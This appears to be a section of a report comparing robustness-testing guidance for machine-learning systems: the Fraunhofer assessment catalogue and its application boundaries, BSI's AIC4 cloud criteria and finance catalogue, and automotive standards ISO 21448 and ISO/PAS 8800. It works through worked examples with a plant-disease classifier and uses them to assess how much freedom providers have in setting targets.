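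An assessment begins by rating the application's need for protection in each dimension as low, medium or high. The assessment can skip a dimension rated low, but Poretschkin and colleagues rule out a low rating for reliability. They argue that if wrong outputs did no harm, a system that produces random outputs could replace the application. Every assessment therefore includes robustness. The need is high if a wrong output can cause bodily injury or major financial damage, and medium if the worst result is medium financial damage. The catalogue gives no sums of money. A ruined potato field might be a medium loss for an insurer but a major one for the farmer, so the provider of the plant classifier would have to decide whose loss counts and justify the rating.

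The provider then derives objectives from the risks and, from those objectives, criteria for checking the result. In a second phase, it takes measures, runs tests and uses the results to argue that the application meets the criteria. Poretschkin and colleagues borrow the idea of analysing each application's risks from IT security, where the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating products, work similarly.

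They deliberately set no minimum values, because a threshold that suits one application would be too lenient or too strict for another. Their example is from Germany's standardisation roadmap for AI, which recommends that machine translations have a BLEU score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Experts can evidently recommend numbers when the use is narrow enough, but a catalogue for all machine-learning applications would need thousands of them.

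### Which disturbances, how often and how strong

The catalogue calls perturbations "disturbances". In the first robustness item, RI-01, the provider examines which disturbances to expect in the application domain, meaning the inputs that the application will receive in operation and should process correctly. Examples include sensor noise, delayed data transfer, an object out of its usual position, and changing weather. Poretschkin and colleagues stress that their lists are incomplete and that developers and independent assessors still have to identify other risks.

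The provider must estimate how often each disturbance will occur and at what intensity. It must also analyse how likely the model is to fail at each intensity and what damage would follow. An invented example shows why both estimates are necessary. Suppose farmers in a trial upload 1,000 photographs, of which 180 are spread evenly across blur levels 1 to 4 and 20 are at level 5. At the published accuracies, the plant classifier would misdiagnose about 5 or 6 of the 180 and about 7 of the 20. A provider that left out level 5 because it affects only one photograph in fifty would miss more than half of the wrong diagnoses due to blur.

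Such figures require field data, which a provider often lacks before release. The catalogue realistically asks for this part of the documentation in qualitative form, so the provider can write "occasional" and "moderate" instead of counting photographs. But the boundary, the targets and the test data all depend on this estimate, so an assessor who wants to challenge them should first ask where the estimate came from.

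The Fraunhofer catalogue lists adversarial examples alongside noise and weather, whereas DIN SPEC 92001-2 treats them separately. According to the catalogue, they are especially relevant for applications with a public interface, such as a free online service or a surveillance camera in the street. Poretschkin and colleagues also regard them as a general sign of weaknesses in the model. On this view, a provider that has ruled out attackers still has some reason to run an adversarial test.

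### What the application boundary decides

From the risk assessment, the provider defines the *application boundary*, the "disturbance level up to which the AI component should correctly process input". For example, the provider of the plant classifier might put the boundary for blur after level 4. An incoming photograph would then fall into one of three groups:

| Input | Example | What the catalogue expects |
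|---|---|---|
| Regular | A sharp photograph of a potato leaf | Correct processing, within the target for standard cases |
| Disturbed, inside the boundary | Blur at levels 1 to 4 | Correct processing, within the target for blur |
| Outside the boundary | Blur at level 5, or a photograph of a shoe | Detection and a planned response, where the risk calls for them |

Under criterion CR-01, the provider has to express the boundary in numbers as far as possible. Poretschkin and colleagues suggest the degree of occlusion (how much of the person is hidden) for a pedestrian detector and the signal-to-noise ratio for a voice assistant. An assessor can measure both in the field, unlike a severity level from 1 to 5. Where numbers are impossible, the provider must at least describe the inputs.

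Drawing the line takes careful thought. Mock and colleagues discuss a system that looks for people in the danger zone of an autonomous vehicle. The provider has to decide whether it must recognise someone at the edge of the picture with only a hand visible, and whether it must recognise someone in full view more than a hundred metres away. Until the provider decides, a tester can't say whether a missed hand is an error, and two testers could report different failure rates for the same detector on the same pictures.

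A separate risk area, called "intercepting errors at model level", covers inputs beyond the boundary. The application should detect these inputs and respond safely, but it doesn't have to process them correctly. One of the catalogue's examples is a voice assistant that receives speech in an unsupported language and could misinterpret it as an order to buy something. For every group of such inputs that needs to be detected, the provider must specify a response, such as handing control to the user. The provider must also set requirements for the detector, including its maximum failure rate and reaction time.

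So a provider that moves level 5 outside the boundary may take on a different duty, while under the ISO/IEC draft it could leave such photographs out of the in-domain assessment. Of 1,000 photographs at level 5, the plant classifier would label about 359 wrongly. If a detector rejected 95% of the 1,000 and asked the farmer for new pictures, 50 would get through, and about 18 of those would be labelled wrongly, provided they were no harder than the rest. Such a detector would probably be more useful to the farmer than a small improvement in the classifier.

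This arrangement has a gap, however, because the provider can leave some inputs from outside the domain undetected if it justifies why detection is unnecessary. It must first analyse whether processing such inputs unhindered would create an unacceptable safety risk or major financial damage. A provider that rates the possible damage from a wrong plant diagnosis as medium could therefore put level 5 outside the boundary and argue that it needs no detector either. The application would then keep giving confident answers about very blurred leaves without failing any criterion.

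The boundary can also depend on how good the model is. Inputs belong outside it if the application could process them only at an unacceptable level of risk, and a weak model reaches that level sooner than a strong one. This makes sense for safety, because an application should refuse what it can't handle, but it is awkward as a measure of robustness. An app that rejected every slightly blurred photograph would have very few disturbances left to withstand, and farmers would stop using it. The provider can choose a metric for the detector that counts false alarms, but the catalogue doesn't require it. The main protection against excessive rejection is the definition of the application domain, which refers to inputs that the provider expects in operation. If one farmer in five sends blurred pictures, the provider of an app that accepts only sharp ones would have to state that it isn't meant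 for those farmers.

### Targets for each disturbance

Under criterion CR-02, the provider chooses the robustness metrics and sets a target interval for each type of disturbance inside the boundary, so a good result under noise can't make up for a bad one under blur. The targets may vary with the risk and the disturbance level. For example, the provider could require 95% accuracy up to level 2 and 90% up to level 4, as long as it justifies both numbers.

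For standard cases, the catalogue lists common metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and a provider that uses none of them must explain why. It also advises assessing reliability with as many different metrics as possible, because developers who optimise for one may neglect everything else. Using several metrics also makes failures on rare classes harder to overlook. In the earlier example of 1,000 leaves, where blur made a model miss half of the diseased ones, accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, but recall for diseased leaves would fall by 50.

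### Coverage and the rotation example

A model can meet every target and still fail in use if the test left out the difficult inputs. Criterion CR-03 therefore concerns *coverage*, the share of the relevant conditions that the test data include. The simplest method is to divide the input space into a grid and check whether each cell contains data. This works only if a few numbers can describe the inputs. A photograph has millions of pixels, but a tester can describe how it was altered with two numbers, the angle of rotation and the level of blur.

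Item ME-01, on test data, gives the example of an image model trained on pictures rotated by 90°. The model may learn to handle exactly those rotations and still fail at 45°, and a test that uses the same 90° steps would not reveal this. A provider that draws training and test data from the same sources, or generates them by the same method, therefore has to discuss whether the test data vary enough to expose such overfitting.

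A grid would expose it too. Dividing the angle into 10° bands gives 36 bands, which with five levels of blur make 180 cells. Pictures at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° fill 20 of them, or 11%. But the provider chooses the cell size, and with 90° bands the same pictures fill all 20 cells, so coverage is 100%. The provider also sets the coverage target, and CR-03 doesn't explicitly require a reason for it, in contrast to the performance targets. An assessor should still ask for one, and for the reason behind the cell size, since a coverage percentage means little without it.

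ME-01 also requires the provider to justify its choice of datasets and show that they suit the disturbances it has described. If it creates test data artificially, for instance with a program that adds fog or with an adversarial attack, it must show that the method is suitable and closely approximates the real disturbance. A provider that adopts the 15 families of the benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich because they are widely used would have to explain how each relates to its application. For images of a winter crop in Bangladesh, the benchmark's frost might be irrelevant, while mud on the lens, which the benchmark lacks, could matter a great deal.

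Under ME-03, the provider documents its search for *corner cases*, inputs so difficult or rare that a random sample would probably not contain them. The catalogue's example is a ball that rolls onto the road from behind a parked vehicle. Adding blur or noise to an ordinary picture can't produce such a case, so somebody has to think of it or find it in recordings.

### Tests before and after installation

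The catalogue separates two kinds of test. In ME-05, the provider tests the AI component (the model and the processing steps directly before and after it) on the datasets from ME-01, and records the values achieved and the lessons learned. In ME-06, the provider tests the whole application in the real world, after developers have built the component into its surroundings. The provider must describe which of the disturbances from RI-01 these tests cover and justify which targets it applies.

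The results can differ because the system around the component changes its inputs. A phone may sharpen a photograph before it reaches the classifier, which could reduce the blur or add artefacts that no test picture contained. The app may also compress photographs for a slow connection. A provider that has tested only the component has not measured either effect.

During operation, the provider monitors inputs where possible, for example by checking that their format and technical quality are adequate. It should also check outputs for plausibility. If a system estimates that a pedestrian is moving at 35 km/h, the application should flag this as implausible and have a second unit verify it. These checks catch some of the disturbances that the risk analysis overlooked, but a plausibility check would miss a wrong diagnosis of a potato leaf, because it looks as plausible as a right one.

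In the overall assessment, the provider must use the tests from ME-05 and ME-06 to show that the component meets the targets. The provider must also show that it has met the criteria on the boundary and on coverage, and document every criterion it has met only partly or not at all.

### The provider's freedom and the duty to justify

Under this procedure, the provider decides which disturbances count, where the boundary lies, how well the model must perform and which data to test it on. Poretschkin and colleagues say that missing the provider's own target does not automatically mean a failed assessment, but that such deviations count in the later summaries. A sceptic could conclude that the catalogue requires extensive documentation but provides no way to reject a system.

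The catalogue requires the provider to give reasons for its metrics, targets and test data, and to relate them to the application. When a third party carries out the assessment, an expert evaluates the "plausibility, completeness and appropriateness" of the documentation. Judging appropriateness makes the quality of the reasons part of the assessment, whereas the ISO/IEC draft leaves it unclear whether an assessor should judge a justification or only check that it exists. The expert could therefore reject a target that the provider had merely fitted to the model's results.

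Assessors can also run their own tests instead of relying on the provider's results, which Poretschkin and colleagues say gives a higher level of assurance. What they can test depends on their access. If they can send inputs to the system and read the outputs, which Owotogbe and colleagues call black-box access, they can repeat a blur test or try a disturbance that the provider left out. An attack that uses the gradient requires white-box access to the model's internals. To judge whether the boundary is in the right place, assessors need the development and deployment documents, because testing more pictures doesn't show how the provider arrived at it.

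The tolerance for deviations is defensible because, if every missed target meant failure, providers would set targets they were certain to meet. A provider that aims for 90% and reports 87% has given an assessor more useful information than one that aims for 80% and passes. The summary for the dimension then weighs the remaining risk against the need for protection, so a shortfall that is tolerable in a route planner may be unacceptable in a pedestrian detector. The final assessment, across all six dimensions, can accept gaps within reasonable limits if the provider plausibly shows that a trade-off makes them unavoidable. For instance, the provider of the plant app might argue that it could improve the classifier only by collecting its users' photographs, which would weaken data protection.

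The catalogue also helps reveal targets that a provider has fitted to the model. In the risk area for standard cases, if a model missed a target during development, the provider must document the miss and the correction it made. An assessor could see from this record that the classifier first failed at level 5 and that the boundary was then moved to level 4. This works only if the target existed when the model failed, because a provider that experiments first and writes its criteria later has no missed targets to report.

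The remaining weakness is that the catalogue sets no reference values for judging a justification, so one assessor may accept 90% accuracy under blur where another demands 95%. Providers of two similar apps could also receive the same favourable assessment with different boundaries, and a farmer comparing the apps would have no easy way of knowing. A developer that uses the catalogue as an internal guideline, which is also an intended use, judges its own justifications. The duty to justify is therefore most useful when the assessor is independent, knows the field and is free to reject a justification.

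### Robustness tests for foundation models

A *foundation model*, such as the model behind a chatbot, is trained on very large and varied data so that other companies can adapt it to many tasks. Fraunhofer extended its approach to these models in a paper by Mock and colleagues, published in German in January 2024 and in English that April. They argue that nobody can prove such a model trustworthy in general, because it has an open-ended number of tasks in an unlimited number of domains, and that describing all its possible inputs systematically is practically impossible. An application boundary therefore makes sense only for a particular application built on the model.

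For text, the domain boundary can still be quite precise. In one research example, a language model is given a description of somebody flipping a coin and has to determine which side is up. The domain allows at most two flips, so a description of three flips is outside it. Another example is a dialogue system that helps people repair their internet connection. It should correctly answer a clumsy description of a broken router, which is inside its domain, but for a cake recipe, which is plainly outside, it only needs to detect that something is wrong.

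The paper also suggests perturbations that a tester of image models wouldn't think of. Mock and colleagues report that the output of foundation models sometimes varies with the word order of the input and is very sensitive to the wording of the *prompt*, the text that sets the task. For example, "My router has been blinking red since yesterday" and "Since yesterday, my router has been blinking red" should lead to the same advice. A tester could treat reordered sentences as one perturbation family and rephrased ones as another. The developer's own instructions to the model need the same testing, because an edit to them could change the application's behaviour for every user.

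Deciding whether a model has passed is harder. A plant classifier either gives the same label after a perturbation or doesn't, but two summaries of a contract can use different words and both be right. Counting every changed output as a failure would make almost any text generator look fragile. Automatic measures such as BERTScore compare the meaning of two texts, but they rely on a second model, which Mock and colleagues warn can influence the result. For critical cases, they consider human evaluation unavoidable, but it is slow and limits how many perturbations a provider can test.

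Public benchmarks have a limited role in this approach. They help a provider choose among foundation models before development, and the makers have often already tested their models for robustness. But a model that summarises news well may do badly on legal texts or tenders, so Mock and colleagues expect developers and auditors to create their own test cases, especially as tasks become more specialised.

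Under the catalogue's ME-01, the provider has to discuss whether the test data differ enough from the training data to reveal overfitting, as in the rotation example. This is difficult for companies that build on foundation models, because they usually can't access the training data. A provider that tests its application with a well-known collection of misspelt sentences can't tell whether those sentences were in the model's training data. Newly written test cases are safer, which is another reason for providers to create their own.

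Foundation models can also help produce tests. Researchers have used them to generate images of critical traffic situations that would be dangerous or expensive to photograph. The catalogue's rule on artificial data would still apply, so the provider would have to show that a generated snowstorm resembles what the car's camera records. If the model that generates the snow is related to the one under test, both may have learned the same errors about what snow looks like.

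A test result may become outdated, because the maker of a foundation model can retrain it and an application may depend on search engines or other external systems whose future behaviour nobody can guarantee. Mock and colleagues therefore want providers to plan, during development, tests that will run while the application is in use. A provider that rents its model from another company would then have to repeat the perturbation tests whenever that company changes the model, and would need a way to find out about each change.

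Fraunhofer appears not to have published a second edition of the catalogue itself. In August 2024, Fraunhofer IAIS (2024) described the catalogue as an important basis for its joint work with BSI, and in February 2025, Fraunhofer IAIS (2025) still called it a "gold standard". Fraunhofer IAIS's *Trustworthy AI Operations* (2026) is a separate paper on running AI systems. The robustness criteria are therefore still those of 2021, and a chatbot provider has to read them together with the paper on foundation models.

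## BSI catalogues: the provider tests and reports, and the customer judges

A company that rents a model from a cloud provider usually can't inspect the training data or watch the tests. BSI wrote its AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4) for such customers. Under AIC4, the provider tests the service and describes how robust it is, an independent auditor checks the provider's work, and the customer decides whether the service is good enough for its own purpose.

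### AIC4 and the cloud catalogue it extends

BSI published its *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* on 2 February 2021. It sets a baseline level of security for cloud services that use standard machine-learning methods, and providers apply it voluntarily. The FAQ in BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* recommends considering AIC4 if machine learning could affect the service's information security, or if customers' risk analysis requires knowing how the service uses machine learning. BSI had in mind methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, and deep neural networks, applied to images, text or speech.

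AIC4 covers only the aspects specific to AI and relies on C5, BSI's general cloud security catalogue, for everything else. For example, C5 criterion OIS-06 requires systematic risk management, and AIC4 criterion SR-02 adds that the provider must consider AI-specific attacks in it. A customer therefore usually needs two audit reports. The audit firm KPMG requires a valid C5 attestation before an AIC4 audit, while BSI says that other comparable cloud catalogues could in principle replace C5.

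In the preface to BSI's *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020* (2020), the agency's president stresses that cloud services need to demonstrate a generally accepted level of security. Nobody has established such a level for the robustness of neural networks, so AIC4, which extends C5, has to treat robustness differently.

### The seven criteria on security and robustness

Mock, Schmitz and colleagues (2021), in *Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, summarise AIC4 criterion by criterion. Theirs is a Fraunhofer study, sponsored by Microsoft, that compares the catalogue with three other documents on trustworthy AI. The area "security and robustness" has seven criteria:

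| Criterion | What the provider has to do | Test of the model or its training? |
|---|---|---|
| SR-01, continuous assessment of threats | Monitor possible attacks, malfunctions and misuse, and turn them into threat scenarios | No |
| SR-02, risk exposure assessment | Build threat models and analyse the likelihood and impact of each threat | No |
| SR-03, regular risk exposure assessment | Repeat that analysis regularly and when new threats appear | No |
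| SR-04, learning pipeline robustness | Simulate attacks that use manipulated data | Yes, of the training process |
| SR-05, model robustness | Try to exploit the model's vulnerabilities | Yes, of the trained model |
| SR-06, countermeasures | Take measures against the threats and have the risk owner accept what remains | No |
| SR-07, residual risk mitigation | Reduce the remaining risk further if it is still unacceptable | No |

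Only SR-04 and SR-05 call for tests, and those tests are attacks. Under SR-04, the provider might add wrongly labelled photographs to a plant classifier's training data, as a malicious user could if the service learns from uploads, and measure how much accuracy falls. This isn't a perturbation test in the usual sense, because it changes the training data rather than the inputs to the trained model. SR-05 is closer to one, because the provider attacks the trained model, for instance with manipulated inputs.

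These criteria hardly address accidental disturbances, such as blur from a shaky hand. Mock and colleagues note that AIC4 ties robustness closely to security, and that its tests focus on manipulated data and weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Accidental disturbances can still fall under SR-01, whose threats include malfunction, but a provider who thinks mainly about attackers could easily miss them.

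The countermeasures also include protection against theft of the model and against *membership inference*, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. A provider may therefore write several pages on robustness without addressing the model's accuracy on poor inputs. Those pages may be useful to a hospital worried about patient records, but a farming cooperative would learn very little from them about how the model handles blurred photos of leaves.

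The study reports no minimum strength for the attacks, no pass mark, and no interval at which the provider must repeat them. It does report that the catalogue requires providers to test at least once a year whether they can restore the service from backups. The study's summary may have omitted details about the attacks, but Mock and colleagues also remark that a quantitative description of the robustness requirement "hardly seems possible", and they apply this to all four documents they compare.

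The formal acceptance in SR-06 is the closest thing to a pass mark. The *risk owner*, the person responsible for a given risk, must accept both the countermeasures and the remaining risk. If they refuse, SR-07 applies. An auditor can check that this acceptance exists. But the risk owner will naturally think first of how an attack would harm the provider, and the same wrong answer may harm a customer much more.

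### Performance requirements and what users send in

For ordinary disturbances, the ten criteria on "performance and functionality" are more useful. They require the provider to define performance goals that fit the application, choose a suitable model and know its limits. The provider must also correct any overfitting found during validation and monitor the service in operation with user feedback and failure reports. According to Mock and colleagues, the provider selects the metrics and sets its own target values.

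One AIC4 requirement comes close to a perturbation test. The provider must carry out a *sensitivity analysis*, calculating the performance metric separately for different parts of the input space. Suppose a model is right on 99% of 900 sharp photographs and 70% of 100 blurred ones. Its overall accuracy is 96.1%, so the provider will notice the weakness only if it measures accuracy on blurred photographs separately. If it divides the same 1,000 photographs by crop or by district instead, it may miss it.

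AIC4's criteria on data quality also affect what the service must withstand. The provider has to define quality requirements for the data it receives in operation and, if customers supply those data, disclose the requirements to them. For example, a provider could state that photographs need a certain sharpness. That would at least warn the customer, who could then build a sharpness check into its own app. The provider must also monitor requests to detect malicious ones. AIC4 is the only one of the four documents in the study that explicitly demands such checks.

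The list also includes a criterion on meeting performance requirements that the provider has agreed to by contract. A customer with enough bargaining power can therefore negotiate a pass mark, such as accuracy above 90% at a stated strength of blur. A small customer who accepts standard terms will rarely have that option.

### Why BSI relies on disclosure

According to BSI, many fundamental questions about the robustness of neural networks have no adequate answer yet, so the extent to which anyone can audit robustness is "also an open question at present". AIC4 therefore requires the provider to analyse systematically what a lack of robustness could cause and to take measures against it. In the audit report, the provider must then tell the customer which form of robustness the service has, how far the provider ensures it, and where its limits are.

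BSI treats explainability the same way and states the reason more explicitly there. The provider's own decisions largely determine what the explainability criteria mean in practice, so BSI wants the provider to be especially open about them. The same reasoning fits robustness, where the provider chooses the attacks, the data and the targets.

This seems to conflict with BSI's description of the catalogue, which says that auditors can "reliably" assess the baseline level. The two statements are compatible if they concern different things. An auditor can reliably establish that a provider has a threat analysis, ran the tests it describes and had the risk owner accept the result. BSI makes no promise about whether the model is robust enough.

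BSI's argument is also stronger for resistance to future attacks, which nobody can certify, than for robustness to a specified perturbation. Any auditor with access to a fixed model can repeat a measurement of how often it errs on 1,000 photographs with a given blur. Owotogbe and colleagues define robustness auditing along these lines, as an assessment of whether the available evidence supports a particular claim within a defined scope. An auditor can do that before the fundamental questions are settled.

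The better argument for disclosure is that a cloud provider doesn't know how its customers will use the service. BSI points out that provider and customer must each do their own risk analysis, and that customers normally lack the information for theirs. A single pass mark would be wrong for many customers, and they would learn less from a "passed" result than from the measurements behind it.

BSI writes that an audit report alone doesn't imply that the service's robustness is appropriate for the intended use, and that the customer has to bear any residual risk. BSI doesn't help select the auditors, and it neither receives nor reviews their reports. It urges customers to analyse each report in depth.

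### What a customer can conclude from the report

Suppose a company offers the plant classifier as a cloud service and reports its accuracy for sharp photographs and for each of the five blur levels. There are two customers. One runs greenhouses with fixed cameras, and the other is an advice line to which farmers send pictures from their phones. If their photographs resemble the provider's test data apart from the blur, each can combine the published accuracies with its own mix of inputs:

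| Out of 1,000 photographs | Greenhouses | Advice line |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 900 | 500 |
| Blur at levels 1 to 4, evenly spread | 90 | 300 |
| Blur at level 5 | 10 | 200 |
| Wrong answers, if the provider reports all levels | about 10 | about 83 |
| Wrong answers, if the provider omits level 5 | 7 to 17 | 11 to 211 |

With the full figures, the greenhouse company can expect about 1% wrong answers and the advice line about 8%. The company might sign at once and the advice line might look for another service, and both would be right. No common threshold could have served them as well, which strongly supports BSI's approach.

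The last row shows the results if the provider leaves out level 5. The greenhouse company hardly needs that level. The advice line can conclude only that between 1% and 21% of its answers will be wrong, a range too wide to be useful for planning. Still, a customer who knows that a fifth of its photographs are very blurred can see that the report doesn't cover them and ask the provider about them. To do this, the customer needs a report that describes the blur well enough for somebody else to reproduce it.

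A missing family of perturbations is easier to overlook. If the advice line's app compresses photographs heavily before sending them, a report that covers only blur and noise omits the main problem, and a customer without a specialist may not notice.

A provider can also mislead with correct numbers. Suppose it tests eight families and finds performance drops of 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 9, 15 and 20 percentage points, an average of 7. If it reports only the first five, the average falls to 2.4, and an auditor who repeats those five tests will confirm every figure. The customer should ask whether the auditor saw the complete record of tests or only the reported ones. BSI says that a proper audit covers all the relevant processes and control measures and documents the results in detail, which gives the auditor good grounds to ask for that record.

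Owotogbe and colleagues define a *robustness claim* as one that identifies the system or component and asserts that it will maintain a stated acceptable behaviour under specified conditions, according to stated acceptance criteria. "The service is robust against image disturbances" meets almost none of these requirements. A customer can use a claim such as "Version 2.3 classifies at least 90% of the test photographs correctly under this blurring program at these settings", even if 90% turns out to be too low for the customer's purpose.

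The customer can usually check robustness to accidental disturbances itself by sending its own photographs to the service and comparing the answers with an expert's. If the service gets all 300 of a random sample of photographs right, the customer can be 95% confident that the error rate on photographs of that kind is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. The advice line might learn more from an afternoon of testing 300 of its farmers' worst pictures than from the whole chapter on robustness.

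This works much less well for attacks. A customer with only black-box access needs far more queries and skill to attack the model, and usually can't tell whether the attacks in the provider's report were strong. Disclosure is therefore least informative for the tests that SR-04 and SR-05 concentrate on.

A report can also go out of date. BSI recommends asking for new reports regularly, for example every year. But it developed AIC4 for services that keep improving with new training data, so the model in use in November may differ from the one the provider tested in January. A customer that keeps its 300 photographs can rerun them every month to check for changes. It should replace them now and then, in case the provider trains on what its customers send.

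BSI acknowledges that the report's value also depends on the auditor's qualifications and independence. KPMG advertises help with both preparing for and obtaining AIC4 "certification", although BSI says that no certification procedure exists. A customer has good reason to ask whether the firm that audited a provider also advised it.

Even a perfect report goes to the customer, who may not be the person harmed by the system's errors. The advice line reads the report and decides that 8% wrong answers are tolerable. BSI states that the customer bears the residual risk, but the farmer who sprays the wrong field suffers the damage, and he never sees the report. In a car, the person at risk may be a pedestrian who has no contract with anyone. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021), a case study on recognising traffic signs, therefore calls for compulsory compliance checks and for concrete test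 criteria in safety-critical uses such as automated driving. BSI has worked on driving in separate projects with the car industry. For cloud services in general, disclosure works best where the customer is competent, can run its own tests and loses its own money if it judges badly.

The AIC4 approach would work better with a common reporting format. Two providers can both present AIC4 reports that no customer can compare, because one tested noise and the other rotation. BSI could ask every provider of an image service to report accuracy for the same few disturbances, at increasing strengths, up to the point where the model fails. BSI would set no pass mark and would leave every decision to the customer.

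### The decision not to update AIC4

BSI has decided not to update the catalogue, because international work on test criteria and methods is still under way and changing quickly. It intends AIC4 as a contribution to that work and to future European certification schemes. The decision is understandable, as a national catalogue that changed every year would compete with the standards it is supposed to influence, but it leaves known gaps open. BSI admits that AIC4 doesn't focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and that the criteria would need adapting for it. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train chatbots. On the same web page, BSI still announces that a revision will deal with such topics, which is hard to reconcile with the decision against an update.

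AIC4 is still used as a reference. In July 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, published a comparison of its AI Controls Matrix with several other frameworks. It found no gap between the matrix and AIC4 for 210 of 247 controls (85%), the highest share of any framework compared. The share for the EU AI Act was 20%. These figures measure overlap in the subjects covered, so two catalogues that both require a test of model robustness can match fully even if neither specifies how hard the test should be.

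### Test criteria for the financial sector

BSI has since turned to individual sectors. In 2023 it invited tenders for *Projekt 587 TP 1*, a project to develop and try out test criteria, requirements and methods for AI in finance. The project, known as AICRIV-Finanz, led to BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, published on 2 June 2025. The catalogue has almost 100 criteria and an accompanying study, according to the consultancy d-fine's publication of the same title.

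The new catalogue is meant to help banks and insurers throughout the EU apply the AI Act, so BSI wrote it in English. *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, by the security consultancy usd, describes it as one of BSI's first industry-specific catalogues and lists robustness, data quality and IT security among its subjects. The catalogue also sets requirements for regular audits.

BSI's catalogue goes further than AIC4 on testing. It suggests methods and tools for technical tests and document checks, and describes a process for applying the criteria. This should help a bank that doesn't know how to begin a robustness test. But even with a suggested method, someone still has to choose the perturbations and their strength, and BSI's description of the catalogue mentions no fixed list, severity levels or pass mark. The description also doesn't show how closely the individual robustness criteria define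 a perturbation.

*Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, a summary by another consultancy, iason, relates the criteria to articles of the AI Act, but those articles don't supply the missing numbers either. Mock and colleagues reported that the Commission's 2021 proposal required providers of high-risk systems to test against metrics and thresholds that they define beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. The final Act kept this duty, so a bank still has to choose its own thresholds.

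Finance would be a promising field for more precise requirements, because lenders ask applicants for much the same information. A tester could delete the entry for years of employment, swap two digits in the postcode or raise every income by 3% to imitate a year of wage growth, and count how many credit decisions change. Not every change would be an error, since an applicant whose income rises from 2,000 to 2,060 euros may rightly qualify for a loan. A typing error in the postcode, however, should make no difference. Someone who knows lending has to specify which decisions should stay the same, and this could be set out once for all banks in a shared catalogue.

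AIC4's division of labour doesn't fit neatly when a bank develops its own credit model. The bank is then both provider and user, so no separate business customer judges the test report. An applicant refused a loan because of a misread form has no robustness report to consult either, so the bank's own auditors and its supervisors have to judge the model's robustness.

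## Automotive guidance: deriving perturbations from driving conditions

Carmakers can measure many of the physical conditions that disturb their systems, such as rain, fog and low sun, and the industry's guidance starts from these conditions. A manufacturer specifies where and when the vehicle may drive itself, analyses what could go wrong under those conditions and tests for it. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 illustrates a similar top-down process with a self-driving car, but the automotive documents also connect each test to the accident it should help prevent.

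### ISO 21448 and triggering conditions

ISO 26262, the older standard on functional safety, deals with malfunctions. But a car can also be dangerous when every part works as designed, for example if its software can't recognise a stop sign in heavy rain. A separate standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF, which concerns hazards that arise because the specification is incomplete or the technology isn't good enough. One of the causes it lists is a lack of robustness to changing sensor inputs and environmental conditions, which ISO considers particularly relevant to machine learning.

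The automotive term for the domain of use is the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to work. A *triggering condition* is a specific condition in a driving situation that activates a weakness in the system, setting off a reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, and the weakness is the poor accuracy of the recognition software.

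Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a car that obeys stop signs by itself, and its engineers notice that a low sun can wash out a sign in the camera image. If the car misses the sign, it enters the junction without braking. Low sun is therefore a potential triggering condition. ISO calls it "potential" until someone has established that it can cause the car not to brake.

Engineers can test the effect of glare by driving towards the sunset, putting a strong lamp behind a sign on a test track or adding glare to recorded pictures. In each case, they vary the angle between the light and the camera's line of sight. This angle is the severity level, and the range to test depends on where and when the car may drive. In a northern winter, for instance, the sun stays low for most of the day.

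Heavy rain is more complicated because it draws streaks across the picture, lowers the contrast, leaves drops on the windscreen and makes the road reflect headlights. A filter that only adds streaks tests one of these effects. ISO also mentions the windscreen's optical properties and the sensor's position, which a tester can easily forget when working with stored pictures.

If the car fails in low sun, the manufacturer can improve the system, restrict the function or have the car hand control to the driver. ISO 21448 has a subclause on each. Restricting the function is the cheapest option, but a driver may still switch the system on outside its operational design domain. The standard treats reasonably foreseeable misuse of this kind as another potential triggering condition. A carmaker that excludes fog therefore still has to consider what happens when somebody uses the system in fog, or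 when fog forms during a journey.

The pass mark is based on the risk of harm. ISO distinguishes an *acceptance criterion*, such as one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics, from a *validation target*, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of Y hours. ISO leaves X and Y to the manufacturer, and its definition of unreasonable risk, which refers to "valid societal moral concepts", doesn't provide a number either. But a manufacturer that has to justify its threshold from accident statistics has less freedom to choose a convenient threshold than one that only has to call its threshold suitable.

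### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas. *What is SOTIF*, a page by the simulation software maker Ansys, explains them as the combinations of known or unknown with safe or unsafe. A stop sign in heavy rain is a known scenario, and a perturbation test helps determine whether it is safe. The standard has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the manufacturer needs proof that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter unknown, unsafe ones.

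No list of perturbations can include the unknown scenarios, so manufacturers look for them by driving many hours on roads and in simulation. If the target is less than one hazardous event in 10,000 hours, and such events occur at a constant rate, the car has to drive for about 30,000 hours without a hazardous event to support the target with 95% confidence. This driving may reveal an unlisted problem, such as a picture of a stop sign on the back of a lorry.

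However, endurance driving can't replace the fog test. If 1% of the 30,000 hours are foggy, the car has driven in fog for only 300 hours. Driving those 300 hours without an event supports a rate below one event per 100 hours of fog, which is a hundred times weaker than the overall target. A manufacturer therefore needs perturbation tests for the rare conditions its engineers know about, as well as long drives for some protection against conditions they don't know about.

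ISO 21448 does not apply to cybersecurity threats and refers to ISO/SAE 21434 for them. A manufacturer may therefore have tested every triggering condition without ever trying an adversarial attack.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

In December 2024, ISO extended both older standards to AI components with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. The document leaves the hazard analysis to vehicle-level engineering and starts from the safety requirements that this analysis has assigned to the AI system. ISO considers it "not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or the product, because AI has too many uses in vehicles and the technology changes quickly. Instead, the manufacturer has to build an *assurance argument* for its own project, using reasoning and evidence to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

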